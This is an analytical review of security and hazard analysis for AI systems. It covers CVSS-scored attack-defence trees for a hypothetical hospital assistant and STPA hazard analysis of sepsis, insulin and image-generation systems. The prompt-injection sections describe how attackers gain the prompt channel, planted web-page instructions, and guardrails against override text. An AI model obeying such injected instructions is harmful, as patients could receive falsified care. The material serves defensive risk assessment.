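The three goals correspond to the standard aims of information security. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi explicitly classify intervening in treatment as a failure of integrity, leaking records as a failure of confidentiality, and disrupting access as a failure of availability. Their 2025 inventory had already named those three properties as its objectives. The goals usefully restate these properties in terms a hospital manager would recognise, but Nagaraja and Bahsi do not report consulting patients or clinicians in choosing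 the goals.

The branches come from the earlier work too. According to *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, every node in the trees matches a threat or safeguard that the researchers had already identified. The goal-driven paper describes its threat elicitation as "component-driven" and only its risk assessment as goal-driven. The researchers listed what could go wrong with the parts, then sorted the results under three outcomes. The trees add combinations, preconditions and consequences to that list, but they were unlikely to produce a kind of attack that wasn't already on it.

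For the refund agent, starting from the loss exposed the split claim. A similar case at the hospital would be a patient who exaggerates his pain to get stronger painkillers. He uses his own account and doesn't tell the model to break its rules, but the medication advice is still wrong. None of the five branches clearly covers him. The closest match is the "malicious user" in the tree, but that user injects a prompt.

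The component list also influences how each study treats poisoned training data. The tree includes it, unlike the 2025 study, only because the hospital may now do some training itself. But a missed cancer harms a patient in the same way whoever trained the model, so someone working back from her diagnosis would have asked about poisoned data in both studies.

Accidents are almost entirely missing because each root is an attacker's goal. A dose that the model invents by itself, for example, has no place in the tree. The closest to an exception is the mixing of patients' contexts, which a programmer's mistake could cause without an attacker, for instance if the orchestrator failed to clear its memory between patients. But the study derives the likelihood of 3 from misconfigurations and insider access, and doesn't estimate how often such a mistake would occur. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*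 likewise acknowledges that the assistant could disclose records by accident, then models how an attacker could obtain them.

The goal-driven paper gives detailed results only for interference with treatment, citing lack of space. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* supplies the other two trees. To leak records, an attacker might recover text the model memorised in training, or receive an answer the system had stored for another patient. To cause disruption, an attacker might flood the model with long prompts, trap its tools in endless loops or overload the outside translator. That study scores the attacks with CVSS, a standard system for rating software vulnerabilities, instead of the 1 to 5 scales.

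The original impact scale would have been hard to apply to those goals because nearly all its descriptions concern clinical harm. If someone copied every patient's record and altered nothing, the closest score might be 1, for "no clinical harm". The NPSA avoids this problem by giving each kind of consequence its own row. In the row for service interruption, losing a service for more than a week scores 4 and losing it permanently scores 5, whether or not a patient is injured.

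Nagaraja and Bahsi map components to threats and then threats to goals, and argue that this "dual mapping" keeps them from overlooking any critical area of the system. It does prevent some omissions. An analyst working only from goals could easily forget the store of model versions, which the inventory covers. A threat that fits under none of the three goals would also suggest that a goal is missing. But both analyses use the same catalogue, so an attack missing from the inventory will probably be missing from the trees. The second analysis is therefore less independent than the one NIST recommends.

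Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to have healthcare professionals and security practitioners review the method and its results. Doctors who see the finished tree could correct an impact score of 4 that should be 5. The researchers would be more likely to learn which outcomes are missing if they asked doctors and patients what they fear before showing them the tree.

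## Scoring the hospital assistant's attack paths and choosing safeguards

A hospital that has ranked its risks still has to decide which safeguards to buy. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, posted online in March 2026) addresses this decision by adding safeguard nodes to the trees for the three goals, which turns them into attack-defence trees. Each safeguard node is attached to the step it makes harder. The researchers score every step, combine the scores into one figure for each path, and then repeat the calculation with safeguards in place.

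The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a 0-to-10 scale published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Nagaraja and Bahsi chose version 3.1 because most of the flaws they wanted to compare against still have scores in that version.

### Scoring a single step

A CVSS base score combines exploitability, which is how easy the attack is, with impact. The exploitability formula multiplies four metrics by a constant:

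E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Metric | What it measures | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special conditions, such as exact timing | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
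| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The easiest attack comes over a network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges and no help from a user. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. If the complexity is high, exploitability drops to 2.22. Complexity has no level between low and high, so a filter that stops half of all malicious prompts and one that stops nearly all of them could have the same effect on the score.

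The privilege weights apply when an attack stays within one security domain. The *CVSS v3.1 Risk Calculator* lists higher weights, 0.68 and 0.50, for attacks that cross into another domain. Nagaraja and Bahsi use the lower weights throughout because all three goals concern the assistant itself. Their scores therefore don't cover an attacker who uses the assistant to reach the hospital's other systems.

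Nobody has built the assistant, so it has no known flaws to score. For each step in an attack path, the researchers search the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue for a similar flaw in an existing product and copy that flaw's four metric values. If several flaws fit, they use the one easiest to exploit. Where an attack on AI has no close match, they adapt the values of the nearest equivalent and explain why.

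Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that without such a large body of scored flaws, any numbers at this stage would be vague. Other people can check the borrowed values, but those values measure how easy it was to attack a different product. A second analyst might also pick a different flaw or score the same one differently.

They also use exploitability to estimate likelihood, which CVSS does not measure. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, stresses that CVSS measures severity and that a risk analysis also has to consider exposure and threat. Like the earlier likelihood scores, exploitability gives little indication of how many people would attempt an attack.

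### Combining steps into a path

The trees need rules for combining exploitability scores:

- an OR node takes the highest score among its children, because the attacker picks the easiest option;
- an AND node takes the lowest, because the attacker has to get through the hardest step;
- an ordered AND node, whose steps must happen in sequence, also takes the lowest.

Each path is an ordered AND of two stages. The attacker first meets one of the preconditions, then carries out the attack. The path's exploitability is therefore the lower of the two stages' scores.

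The preconditions also affect the second stage through what the paper calls the majority attack complexity. If more than half of the preconditions have low complexity, the execution step gets low complexity. Otherwise, including in a tie, it gets high complexity. The idea is that an attacker who got in through a rare timing error has a less stable position than one who logged in with a stolen password. The execution step keeps its own values for the other three metrics so the calculation doesn't count the same privileges twice.

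This rule is the researchers' own addition to CVSS. Under FIRST's *User Guide*, by contrast, an analyst scoring an attack that requires a particular configuration assumes that the system already has it, as long as the configuration is reasonable.

Impact enters only at the root. CVSS calculates it from the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each with a weight of 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The equations, which also appear in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, are:

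- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)];
- base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

The researchers don't score impact at the lower nodes. Stealing a login, for example, can lead to false medical advice or a leaked record, and is equally easy either way. If the theft had its own impact score, a path through it would count the final harm twice, and the analyst couldn't reuse that part of the tree under another goal.

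### The prompt injection branch

The tree has five ways to gain control of the prompt channel, all of them over a network.

| Precondition | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's account | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Infect a user's device | Low | None | None | 3.89 |
| Misuse an authorised account | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Steal an access key | Low | Low | Required | 2.07 |
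| Intercept the web session | High | None | None | 2.22 |

These are alternatives, so the OR rule gives the group the infected device's score of 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the execution step does too. Direct and indirect injection both score 3.89. The path takes the lower score, which is also 3.89.

The researchers assume a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality or availability, which gives an impact score of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 makes 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5. CVSS classes this as high severity.

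### Four sets of safeguards

In this model, a safeguard changes one or more of the four metrics. Multi-factor authentication, for example, raises the privileges needed to take over an account from low to high, which lowers that step's score from 2.84 to 1.23. Each safeguard has a cost level from 1 to 4. Level 1 is a small configuration change by one engineer that users never notice. Level 3 takes several teams and causes noticeable inconvenience, and level 4 is an organisation-wide programme that changes how people work.

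Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four combinations for the prompt injection branch.

| Safeguards | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden the main precondition | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Add guardrails to the execution step | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
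| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

In the first combination, the hospital makes sessions work only on registered devices that pass a security check. This cuts the infected-device route's score from 3.89 to 1.62, but an attacker can still take over an account or misuse an authorised one, with a score of 2.84. The gain is limited because the attacker can switch routes, just as paying the safe's owner more did little to stop the thief in Schneier's example.

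Nagaraja and Bahsi also score a cheaper measure for the same precondition, software that detects malware on users' devices. Its cost is level 2, and it lowers the infected-device route to 2.22. They don't include it as a separate scenario, but their formulas would again give a path value of 2.84 and a score of 6.5, so moving up to cost level 3 would not reduce the hospital's score further.

Hardening all five preconditions takes more work.

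| Precondition | Safeguard | Exploitability before | Exploitability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's account | Multi-factor authentication, short-lived session tokens | 2.84 | 0.71 |
| Infect a user's device | Sessions that work only on checked devices | 3.89 | 1.62 |
| Misuse an authorised account | Access limited by role | 2.84 | 1.23 |
| Steal an access key | Keys with narrower permissions | 2.07 | 0.90 |
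| Intercept the web session | Stronger encryption and certificate checks | 2.22 | 1.62 |

The easiest remaining option scores 1.62. Three of the five preconditions now have high complexity, so the majority rule also lowers the execution step to 2.22, even though the hospital has done nothing to the prompts. The path score is 1.62, and 1.62 + 3.60 rounds up to 5.3.

The third combination leaves the preconditions alone and adds guardrails to the prompts. The hospital converts unusual characters to a standard form, separates instructions from data in marked fields, and blocks text that tries to override earlier instructions. Execution falls to 2.22 and the score to 5.9. Under the formula, the first measure alone produces the whole reduction because it raises attack complexity to high, the top level in CVSS. The other two could still stop attacks that the first misses.

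Human approval is the most burdensome safeguard, at level 4, because it takes clinicians' time every day. It lowers the execution step from 2.22 to 1.62, but the final score stays at 5.3. This is because the path takes the lower of its two stage values, and hardening the preconditions had already brought that down to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a strength of the method because a hospital can tell when it would be "double-paying" for protection. They would still consider approval as a last resort for actions that could seriously harm a patient.

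That result doesn't hold for an attacker who plants an instruction on a public web page, because this attack needs none of the five preconditions. The paper doesn't score it separately, but if the execution step stands alone, the same formulas give 7.5 however well the hospital protects its logins and devices. Guardrails would reduce the score to 5.9, and adding human approval would reduce it further, to 5.3.

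The value of human approval also depends on how carefully people check. In the formula, the clinician's involvement changes user interaction from "none" to "required", which multiplies exploitability by 0.62/0.85, or about 0.73. The formula gives the same reduction whether the doctor compares the advice with the patient's record or approves everything without reading it.

Other safeguards, such as logging, alerts, audits and frequent changes of access keys, don't affect the score. They help a hospital notice an attack or limit the damage, but the researchers don't count them as making a single successful attack harder. The researchers recommend using them alongside the scored ones, though a manager who chose safeguards only by how much they reduce the score would leave them out.

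A hospital can't budget from the cost levels either. Hardening all five preconditions includes the device checks from the first combination and measures for the other four preconditions, yet its cost is listed as 2–3, while the device checks alone are listed as 3. The table gives the range of levels among the measures, and a hospital can't add those levels up. Nagaraja and Bahsi say that the levels only rank the measures and that each hospital would have to map them to its own budget. The table can therefore help rule out a safeguard that changes nothing, but it can't show which combination gives the largest reduction per unit of cost, which is the paper's question.

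Even the best combination covers only one of the five branches under "intervening in medical procedures", and an attacker can choose any of them. If prompt injection fell to 5.3, three other branches would still score 7.5, and so would the goal. The paper also gives a second set of scenarios for orchestration errors, with scores of 6.5, 5.3, 5.3 and 5.3 in the same order.

### Why nearly every branch scores 7.5

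Before any safeguards, 13 of the 15 branches in the paper's tables have the same score.

| Goal | Branches | Branches at 7.5 | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening in medical procedures | 5 | 4 | Interception of the web session, 5.9 |
| Leaking health records | 3 | 3 | None |
| Disrupting access | 7 | 6 | Flooding the model with prompts, 6.5 |

These 13 branches score 7.5, which is the maximum because exploitability can't exceed 3.89 and the researchers give every goal an impact of 3.60.

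Nagaraja and Bahsi give two main reasons for the clustering. They chose attacks that come over a network and usually need little skill, no privileges and no help from a user. They also gave each goal exactly one high impact: integrity for treatment, confidentiality for records and availability for access. The assessment also assumes a system without safeguards. The OR rule contributes to the clustering because a single easy precondition can raise a whole group to 3.89, however difficult the others are.

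The equal impact scores remove much of the reason for starting from goals, because a fatal drug error and a leaked list of appointments would both get 3.60. The earlier study's scales at least distinguished between life-threatening and recoverable harm.

Exploitability has also lost distinctions that the same researchers drew earlier for the same five branches.

| Branch | Likelihood in the earlier study (1–5) | Exploitability in CVSS |
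|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 3.89 |
| Session mismanagement | 3–4 | 3.89 |
| Interception of the web session | 3 | 2.22 |
| Orchestration errors | 2–3 | 3.89 |
| Model tampering | 2–3 | 3.89 |

Orchestration errors and model tampering were among the least likely attacks in the first study, but are now rated as easy as CVSS allows. Interception has dropped from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. One reason is that CVSS has no metric for domain knowledge, which counted as a major obstacle to attacking the orchestrator in the first study. The borrowed flaws may be another reason, since an orchestrator that accepts commands from anyone on the internet is much easier to attack than one on a closed hospital network.

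A similar problem arises with training records. An attacker can extract them from the model only if the model memorised them, which a hospital could investigate. But none of the four metrics fits that condition, so the researchers assume it holds in the scenario and leave it out of the score.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, had already found that CVSS does not distinguish well between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, and had three language models score them under CVSS and three other systems. They then averaged the answers and checked the models' reasoning themselves. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and attack complexity was the only CVSS metric that varied much. All eight evasion attacks, which make small changes to a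 text so that the model misinterprets it, scored either 7.5 or 5.9.

The scores were not entirely uniform, though, as the eight prompt injection attacks ranged from 5.9 (medium severity) to 9.3 (critical). Averaging may also have hidden some differences. For one jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, the three models' answers produced scores of 8.7, 7.4 and 5.9, and the averaged metrics gave 7.5. The next two jailbreaks on the list also scored 7.5.

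Nagaraja and Bahsi cite this study and argue that CVSS can make more meaningful distinctions once an analyst joins separate attacks into paths. Their base scores don't support that, since 15 paths produced only three different values. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because Mansour Bahar and Wazan let impact and scope vary from attack to attack, but a hospital would want to make those distinctions too.

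More variation in the scores wouldn't be enough by itself. *SkillVetBench* (2026) uses CVSS 4.0 to score skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The average scores range from 1.84 for skills that expose data to 4.54 for skills that poison an agent's memory. But a language model acting as a judge rated the data-exposing skills as suspicious, because their instructions could cause an agent to send data elsewhere while it runs. CVSS may therefore have given a serious category the lowest average, even though its scores varied between categories.

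Nagaraja and Bahsi respond that the absolute score matters less than how far it falls when a hospital adds safeguards, and that the tree shows where to add them. Prompt injection and orchestration errors both start at 7.5, but prompt injection calls for protected devices and better checks on prompts, while orchestration errors call for checks on tasks and stored data. The results partly support this response, since safeguards on the execution step alone reduce prompt injection to 5.9 and orchestration errors to 5.3. However, an engineer would learn much of this from the tree without any scores, and tied scores don't help a manager decide which of 13 branches to fix first. The reductions are also only as reliable as the assumption that a given safeguard moves a metric from one level to the next.

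The researchers suggest rescoring the trees with CVSS 4.0. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that this version adds a metric for attack requirements and divides user interaction into passive and active. An attack that works only if the model has memorised records could then count as having a requirement. Changing versions would not, by itself, fix the problems with the rules for combining steps.

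### Testing the combination rules

Neither of the two calculations below appears in the paper, but both use its rules.

An attack with one step, an exploitability of 3.89 and an impact of 3.60 scores 7.5. If the attacker has to complete three steps, each with an exploitability of 3.89, the score is still 7.5, because an AND node takes the lowest exploitability among its steps. But the longer attack takes more time and gives the hospital three chances to stop it. If each step succeeded half the time, independently of the others, the whole attack would succeed one time in eight.

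Taking the lowest score makes sense for some purposes. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) shows that the correct rule depends on what the analyst wants to know. In its example, an insider can attack a server by getting a connection for €100 and a password for €200, or a thief can steal the machine for €400. To find the attacker's minimum cost, the AND node adds the insider's two costs to get €300, and the OR node picks that over the thief's €400. The lowest-exploitability rule instead measures how hard the hardest single step is. That helps show whether an attacker has the necessary skill, but it is a poor guide to the likelihood of a long attack.

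Multiplying probabilities wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Kordy and colleagues point out that an analyst can calculate probabilities step by step up the tree only if the actions are independent. In the hospital, one stolen login might satisfy several steps at once.

The second calculation, which concerns the majority rule, assumes that misusing an authorised account is the only way to control the prompt. This misuse has an exploitability of 2.84 and low complexity, so the execution step stays at 3.89. The path takes the lower figure, 2.84, and the score is 6.5.

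A mistake in the hospital's encryption then lets an attacker intercept the web session as well. This second precondition has an exploitability of 2.22 and high complexity. The OR rule still gives the preconditions 2.84. But one precondition now has low complexity and the other high, and a tie counts as high, so the execution step drops from 3.89 to 2.22. The path falls to 2.22 and the score to 5.9, which makes the system appear safer even though the attacker has gained an option and lost nothing.

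Resolving ties as high complexity lowers the score, which is the opposite of cautious for a defender, although Nagaraja and Bahsi call it "conservative". A cautious rule would assume that the attacker chooses the precondition that leaves the next step easy.

The paper's own illustration also contains a tie. It has two preconditions, one at 2.8 with low complexity and one at 1.6 with high complexity. The paper calls high complexity a "tie-free majority", but that result comes from the default for ties. The paper then assumes 2.1 for the execution step, so the path gets the lower of 2.8 and 2.1. Adding an impact of 3.60 gives a score of 5.7. However, the CVSS weights can't produce 2.1 for a step with high complexity. The closest possible value is 2.22, which would make the score 5.9.

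A small change would fix the majority rule. The analyst could pair each precondition with the execution step, use that precondition's own complexity for the pair, and take the easiest pair. Adding an option could then never lower the score, and the path in the encryption example would stay at 2.84. For the prompt injection branch, this method gives the same five scores as the paper, from 7.5 with no safeguards to 5.3 with human approval.

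## Three AI systems analysed from what stakeholders could lose

The hospital assistant's attack trees have no branch for a dose that the model makes up without being attacked. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the patient's injury and looks for anything that could lead to it, including attacks, accidents and designs that work as intended. Engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use it widely. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied it to three AI systems and wrote up the result as a guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They first posted it in 2024 and have since revised it.

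### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the early 2000s. STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control, meaning that someone or something was supposed to keep the system within safe limits and didn't. Older methods mostly treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and causes the next to break.

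Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives the example of a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted, and gas built up. An automatic device then closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The safety devices had all worked as designed until the vessels burst, so an engineer could have tested each one and found nothing wrong.

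STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be a person, organisation or program, directs a controlled process. The controller issues control actions, such as commands, and gets feedback about their effects. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state.

A process model can be wrong. In an example from Thomas (2024), a spacecraft lander's legs vibrate as they unfold, and a sensor registers the vibration as a touchdown. The computer's process model then wrongly places the lander on the ground, so the computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air. In a case described in slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, this happened 40 metres above the surface.

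This is why the analyst doesn't need to assume an attacker in STPA. The analyst first asks which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances, then how a controller could come to give them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the idea to AI and points out that each AI in a system may operate exactly as trained and still lead to a loss. The refund agent's split claim is a small example, because the agent gets no feedback about the customer's earlier claims on the same order.

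### The steps of the analysis

The PHASE study followed the method in a manual by Leveson and Thomas (2018), *STPA Handbook*. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses (STPA's word for unacceptable outcomes) and derive the hazards, the states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough.
2. Draw the control structure, with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback.
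3. Go through the control actions and find the circumstances in which each would lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. Find the loss scenarios, which are the reasons why a controller might take an unsafe action.

The results then become safety requirements, which are constraints on how people build and use the system.

For the third step, the analyst has a short checklist. A control action can be unsafe because the controller:

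- doesn't take it when it is needed;
- takes it when it is dangerous, or takes it incorrectly;
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- continues it for too long or stops too soon (this applies only to continuous actions, such as pumping).

A complete unsafe control action has five parts. The table shows them for the lander and the refund agent.

| Part | Lander | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
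| Source (the controller) | Onboard computer | Agent |
| Type | Takes the action when it is dangerous | Takes the action when it is dangerous |
| Control action | Switch off the thrusters | Issue a refund |
| Context | The lander is still in the air | Earlier refunds on the order have already reached $50 |
| Link to a hazard | The lander falls too fast to land safely | Large refunds go out without an employee's approval |

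The context is essential because the lander has to switch off its thrusters once it is on the ground. A list of its parts would include the thruster switch but wouldn't show when using it is dangerous.

The fourth step depends most on the analyst's imagination. PHASE suggests looking for faults in how the controller decides, in its process model, and in the feedback it gets. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure to help new analysts who get stuck and to make gaps easier to find.

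None of the steps in STPA involves estimating likelihood. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls keep the system within its limits, and Leveson explicitly contrasts this with multiplying the probability of failure by its severity. This approach suits systems that nobody has built yet. But someone with thirty unsafe control actions and a small budget still has to decide which to address first, and STPA doesn't rank them.

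### Three systems at three stages

Rismani and her colleagues chose systems that use different kinds of AI and leave people with different amounts of control.

| System | What it does | How the researchers gathered information |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning, the Netherlands | Predicts a serious infection in preterm infants before doctors suspect it | A meeting with the machine-learning developer and data scientist, and a peer-reviewed paper about the project |
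| Insulin controller, Canada | Chooses insulin doses for an artificial pancreas | Regular meetings with two researchers, one of whom had developed algorithms for this purpose |
| Text-to-image tools for storyboarding | Turn a written description into a picture that a filmmaker can show a client | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, covering developers and artists |

The insulin controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Neither medical system was being used to treat patients. The insulin controller was still a research project, and the sepsis system was running in "shadow mode", meaning it made predictions but doctors did not use them for diagnosis.

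Each system got three analyses, each with a different system boundary, which marks what the analysis covers. For the sepsis system, the boundaries were data collection, model development and clinical use. The lead author spent about 10 to 12 hours on each of the three analyses of text-to-image tools.

### From an infant's death to a requirement

Late-onset sepsis begins after an infant's first week of life. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often detect it only when it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, but these can harm an infant who doesn't need them. An earlier warning could help doctors detect sepsis sooner and avoid prescribing unnecessary antibiotics.

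The researchers list five losses for this system: death or injury of the infant, lost time, damage to the physician's reputation, loss of the patient's privacy, and lower quality of care or technology. Readers can trace the first loss through the analysis of clinical use.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | The infant dies or suffers an injury |
| Hazard | The physician diagnoses sepsis too late |
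| Control structure | The warning system sends alarms to the physician, who orders tests from the laboratory and treats the infant |
| Unsafe control action | The physician doesn't order a blood culture when the infant is developing sepsis |
| Loss scenario | The system gives no alarm, and the physician takes this to mean that the risk is low |
| Safety requirement | The screen must distinguish "low risk" from "no recent data", and staff must keep up their usual checks when there is no alarm |

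The PHASE guideline does not cover how to write requirements, so the last row only illustrates what could follow from the scenario.

The physician in this chain makes a reasonable decision based on misleading information. A more accurate model would make the scenario rarer, but it wouldn't change how she interprets the absence of an alert. A more sensitive alarm can send too many alerts, which is another unsafe control action in the study. Doctors can then ignore the system or switch it off, and miss a real case.

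The control structure also depends on hospital policy, so it can differ between hospitals with the same software and list of components. If physicians are free to ignore the system, they are at the top of the diagram and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to use it, the system goes above them because its alarm limits what they can decide.

The same loss can begin much earlier, with the training data. One hazard is that the data include information that exists only because a physician already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order an extra test whenever an infant worries them, a model could learn to associate that test with sepsis and do well on past records. On the ward, it would warn doctors only after they were already worried, so it would be useless as an early alarm. The related loss scenario is that the data team didn't ask physicians which data to collect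 or how to process them.

The researchers identified nine unsafe control actions in data collection, 12 in model development and 12 in clinical use.

### What changed for insulin and images

In the insulin system, machines have nearly all the control. The reinforcement-learning program sets the dose and timing of the insulin, the pump delivers it, and a glucose monitor measures the result. The patient is at the bottom of the diagram and has no direct way to send feedback to the pump or the program. The only two hazards are too large a dose and too small a dose.

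The analysis of this device produced 17 unsafe control actions. All were functional problems, such as a late dose or a wrong glucose reading, and none directly concerned a social or ethical risk. Such risks appeared when the researchers moved the boundary of the analysis to the program's design. A developer might train the program in a simulation that represents only some kinds of patients, and it would then choose worse doses for everyone else. This matters because the project hopes personalised treatment will help people with several illnesses and people from minority groups, who often don't qualify for the clinical trials that determine standard doses.

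With a third boundary, around patient care, the diagram again included people. A caregiver might misread an alert, or a physician might prescribe the device to someone it doesn't suit.

For the text-to-image tools, the possible losses are instead creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, and nobody's life is at stake. A public demonstration of such a tool usually contains at least three models: one to check the user's prompt, one to make the picture, and one to check the picture. Two groups of employees control these models. A responsible-AI team sets requirements for the filters, and a product team puts the tool together.

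Many of the 16 unsafe control actions at this stage come from poor coordination between the two teams. In one scenario, the responsible-AI team has too many reviews to do and delivers its new filters late. The product team launches with old settings that were meant for a different use and block legitimate prompts. In STPA's terms, the hazard is that the system can't generate an image, and the losses include creativity and accessibility. Testing each model separately wouldn't reveal this problem, but it might be prevented by a requirement that nobody release the tool until the responsible-AI team has approved the filter settings.

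The researchers found 22 unsafe control actions in the preparation of training data and nine in the filmmaker's use of the tool. Some of the nine have little to do with AI, such as a client giving the filmmaker vague goals. Across the three analyses, the researchers also found that filters based on English words could affect how the language changes, a possible harm they had not seen described before.

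### Fitting the method to AI

Rismani and her colleagues conclude that STPA's concepts and steps work for AI, with some adaptations:

- **Opacity.** Developers choose a model's training data and structure, but they don't directly control what it learns and may not understand it. A boundary around the model alone would therefore contain little that anyone can control. The researchers put their boundaries around stages of work, such as data processing, where people do make decisions.
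- **Autonomy.** An AI system can be a controller, a controlled process, or both, so the analyst has to establish who can overrule whom. New abilities may also appear after training. PHASE treats these as possible new control actions and recommends updating the analysis when the control structure changes.
- **Complex output.** Nobody can list every picture that a text-to-image model might produce, or describe its harms only in terms of injury and property damage. PHASE adds losses of performance, such as public trust, and social losses, such as justice or privacy. Analysts can find these in published lists of AI harms, in regulations, and by asking the communities affected.

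The study claims that its method lets analysts find hazards that arise from the whole system, including small problems that add up, and account for social causes, such as a rushed launch. It also claims that analysts can trace a harm back to the people who could prevent it and keep the analysis up to date as the system changes.

The example of the late filters supports the first three claims well, because the chain links a blocked artist to two particular teams and the timing of their work. The case for the fourth is mostly theoretical. A control diagram has places to record that a model or a team has changed, but none of the examples follows a system through such a change and shows that the revised analysis caught a new hazard.

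Four graduate students in a responsible-AI course tested an early draft of the guideline. The researchers report that the pilot helped them validate and improve it. A test with four students can reveal confusing instructions, but not whether beginners would find the same hazards as an experienced analyst.

### Whose losses count

PHASE recommends listing four to six losses and no more than ten, so an analysis has to leave some out. The researchers argue that writing the losses down encourages stakeholders to discuss and agree on priorities. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about which harms from AI matter.

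The study's lists of losses show the effect of this choice. For the insulin system, the study notes that family caregivers worry about the patient and want to protect their own mental health, but none of the four losses mentions caregivers. For text-to-image tools, it identifies non-consensual sexual images as a harm, yet none of the six losses clearly covers the person in the picture. The closest is reputation, which in the study refers to artists, development teams and companies. The losses came from values that artists, engineers and responsible-AI staff had raised, which explains this gap. The refund agent's managers left a similar gap.

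The researchers list parents as stakeholders in the sepsis system, but they got their information from the developers and published work. They also left parents and nurses out of the clinical diagram to keep it simple, although a nurse may well be the first to notice that an infant is getting worse.

The analysts had also developed the guideline, and they had to make many judgements. For example, the insulin analysis treats the monitor's glucose readings as a control action, although they look like feedback under the guideline's own definition. In the sepsis analysis, "diagnoses too late" is a hazard and delayed diagnosis is also an unsafe control action, so part of that chain is circular. Another team might draw both diagrams differently. Rismani and her colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the result, and they call for industry standards. They also warn that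 a company could use a poor analysis to defend an unsafe design.

Limited access to company information also constrains the analysis. Outsiders can do some of it. The analysis of text-to-image tools, for example, used interviews and a public description of the data behind one model, without details of any particular product. But a regulator would need help from inside a company to learn that its responsible-AI team is overloaded.

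The number of unsafe control actions doesn't show how well the method performed, because nobody knows how many there were to find. The researchers had previously compared STPA with a component-based method on text-to-image models, but they applied only STPA to the two medical systems. The sepsis system's developers could check the results by recording which of the predicted problems occur while it runs in shadow mode, before any infant's treatment depends on it.

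### Bringing attackers in

STPA-Sec is the security version of the method. Slides by Thomas (2013) list it as a separate tutorial alongside basic STPA. The analyst can keep the same losses, hazards and control structure, and include deliberate causes when looking for loss scenarios. Leveson now presents security as an ordinary use of STPA, which looks for any scenario that leads to a loss, intentional or not.

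In the sepsis system, the physician might fail to order a blood culture for several reasons:

- a sensor comes loose, and the system stops receiving the infant's heart rate;
- the alarm threshold is too high for very small infants;
- someone alters the heart-rate data so that a sick infant looks healthy.

Only the last involves an attacker. The harm is the same in all three, but the safeguards differ. A warning about missing data would reveal the loose sensor but not a forged signal that looks normal. To stop the forgery, the hospital would need to verify where the data came from, and the attacker might then try another route. Attack trees are better suited to comparing those routes.

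STPA-Sec is also better suited to attacks that make a controller do the wrong thing than to data theft. Someone who copies patients' records doesn't change any command, so the analyst has to look for a missing control, such as encryption that an administrator failed to apply.

### Agents that use tools

None of the three PHASE cases involves an agent that can choose among tools, but more recent studies do. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent has three tools, for listing events, changing events and sending e-mails.

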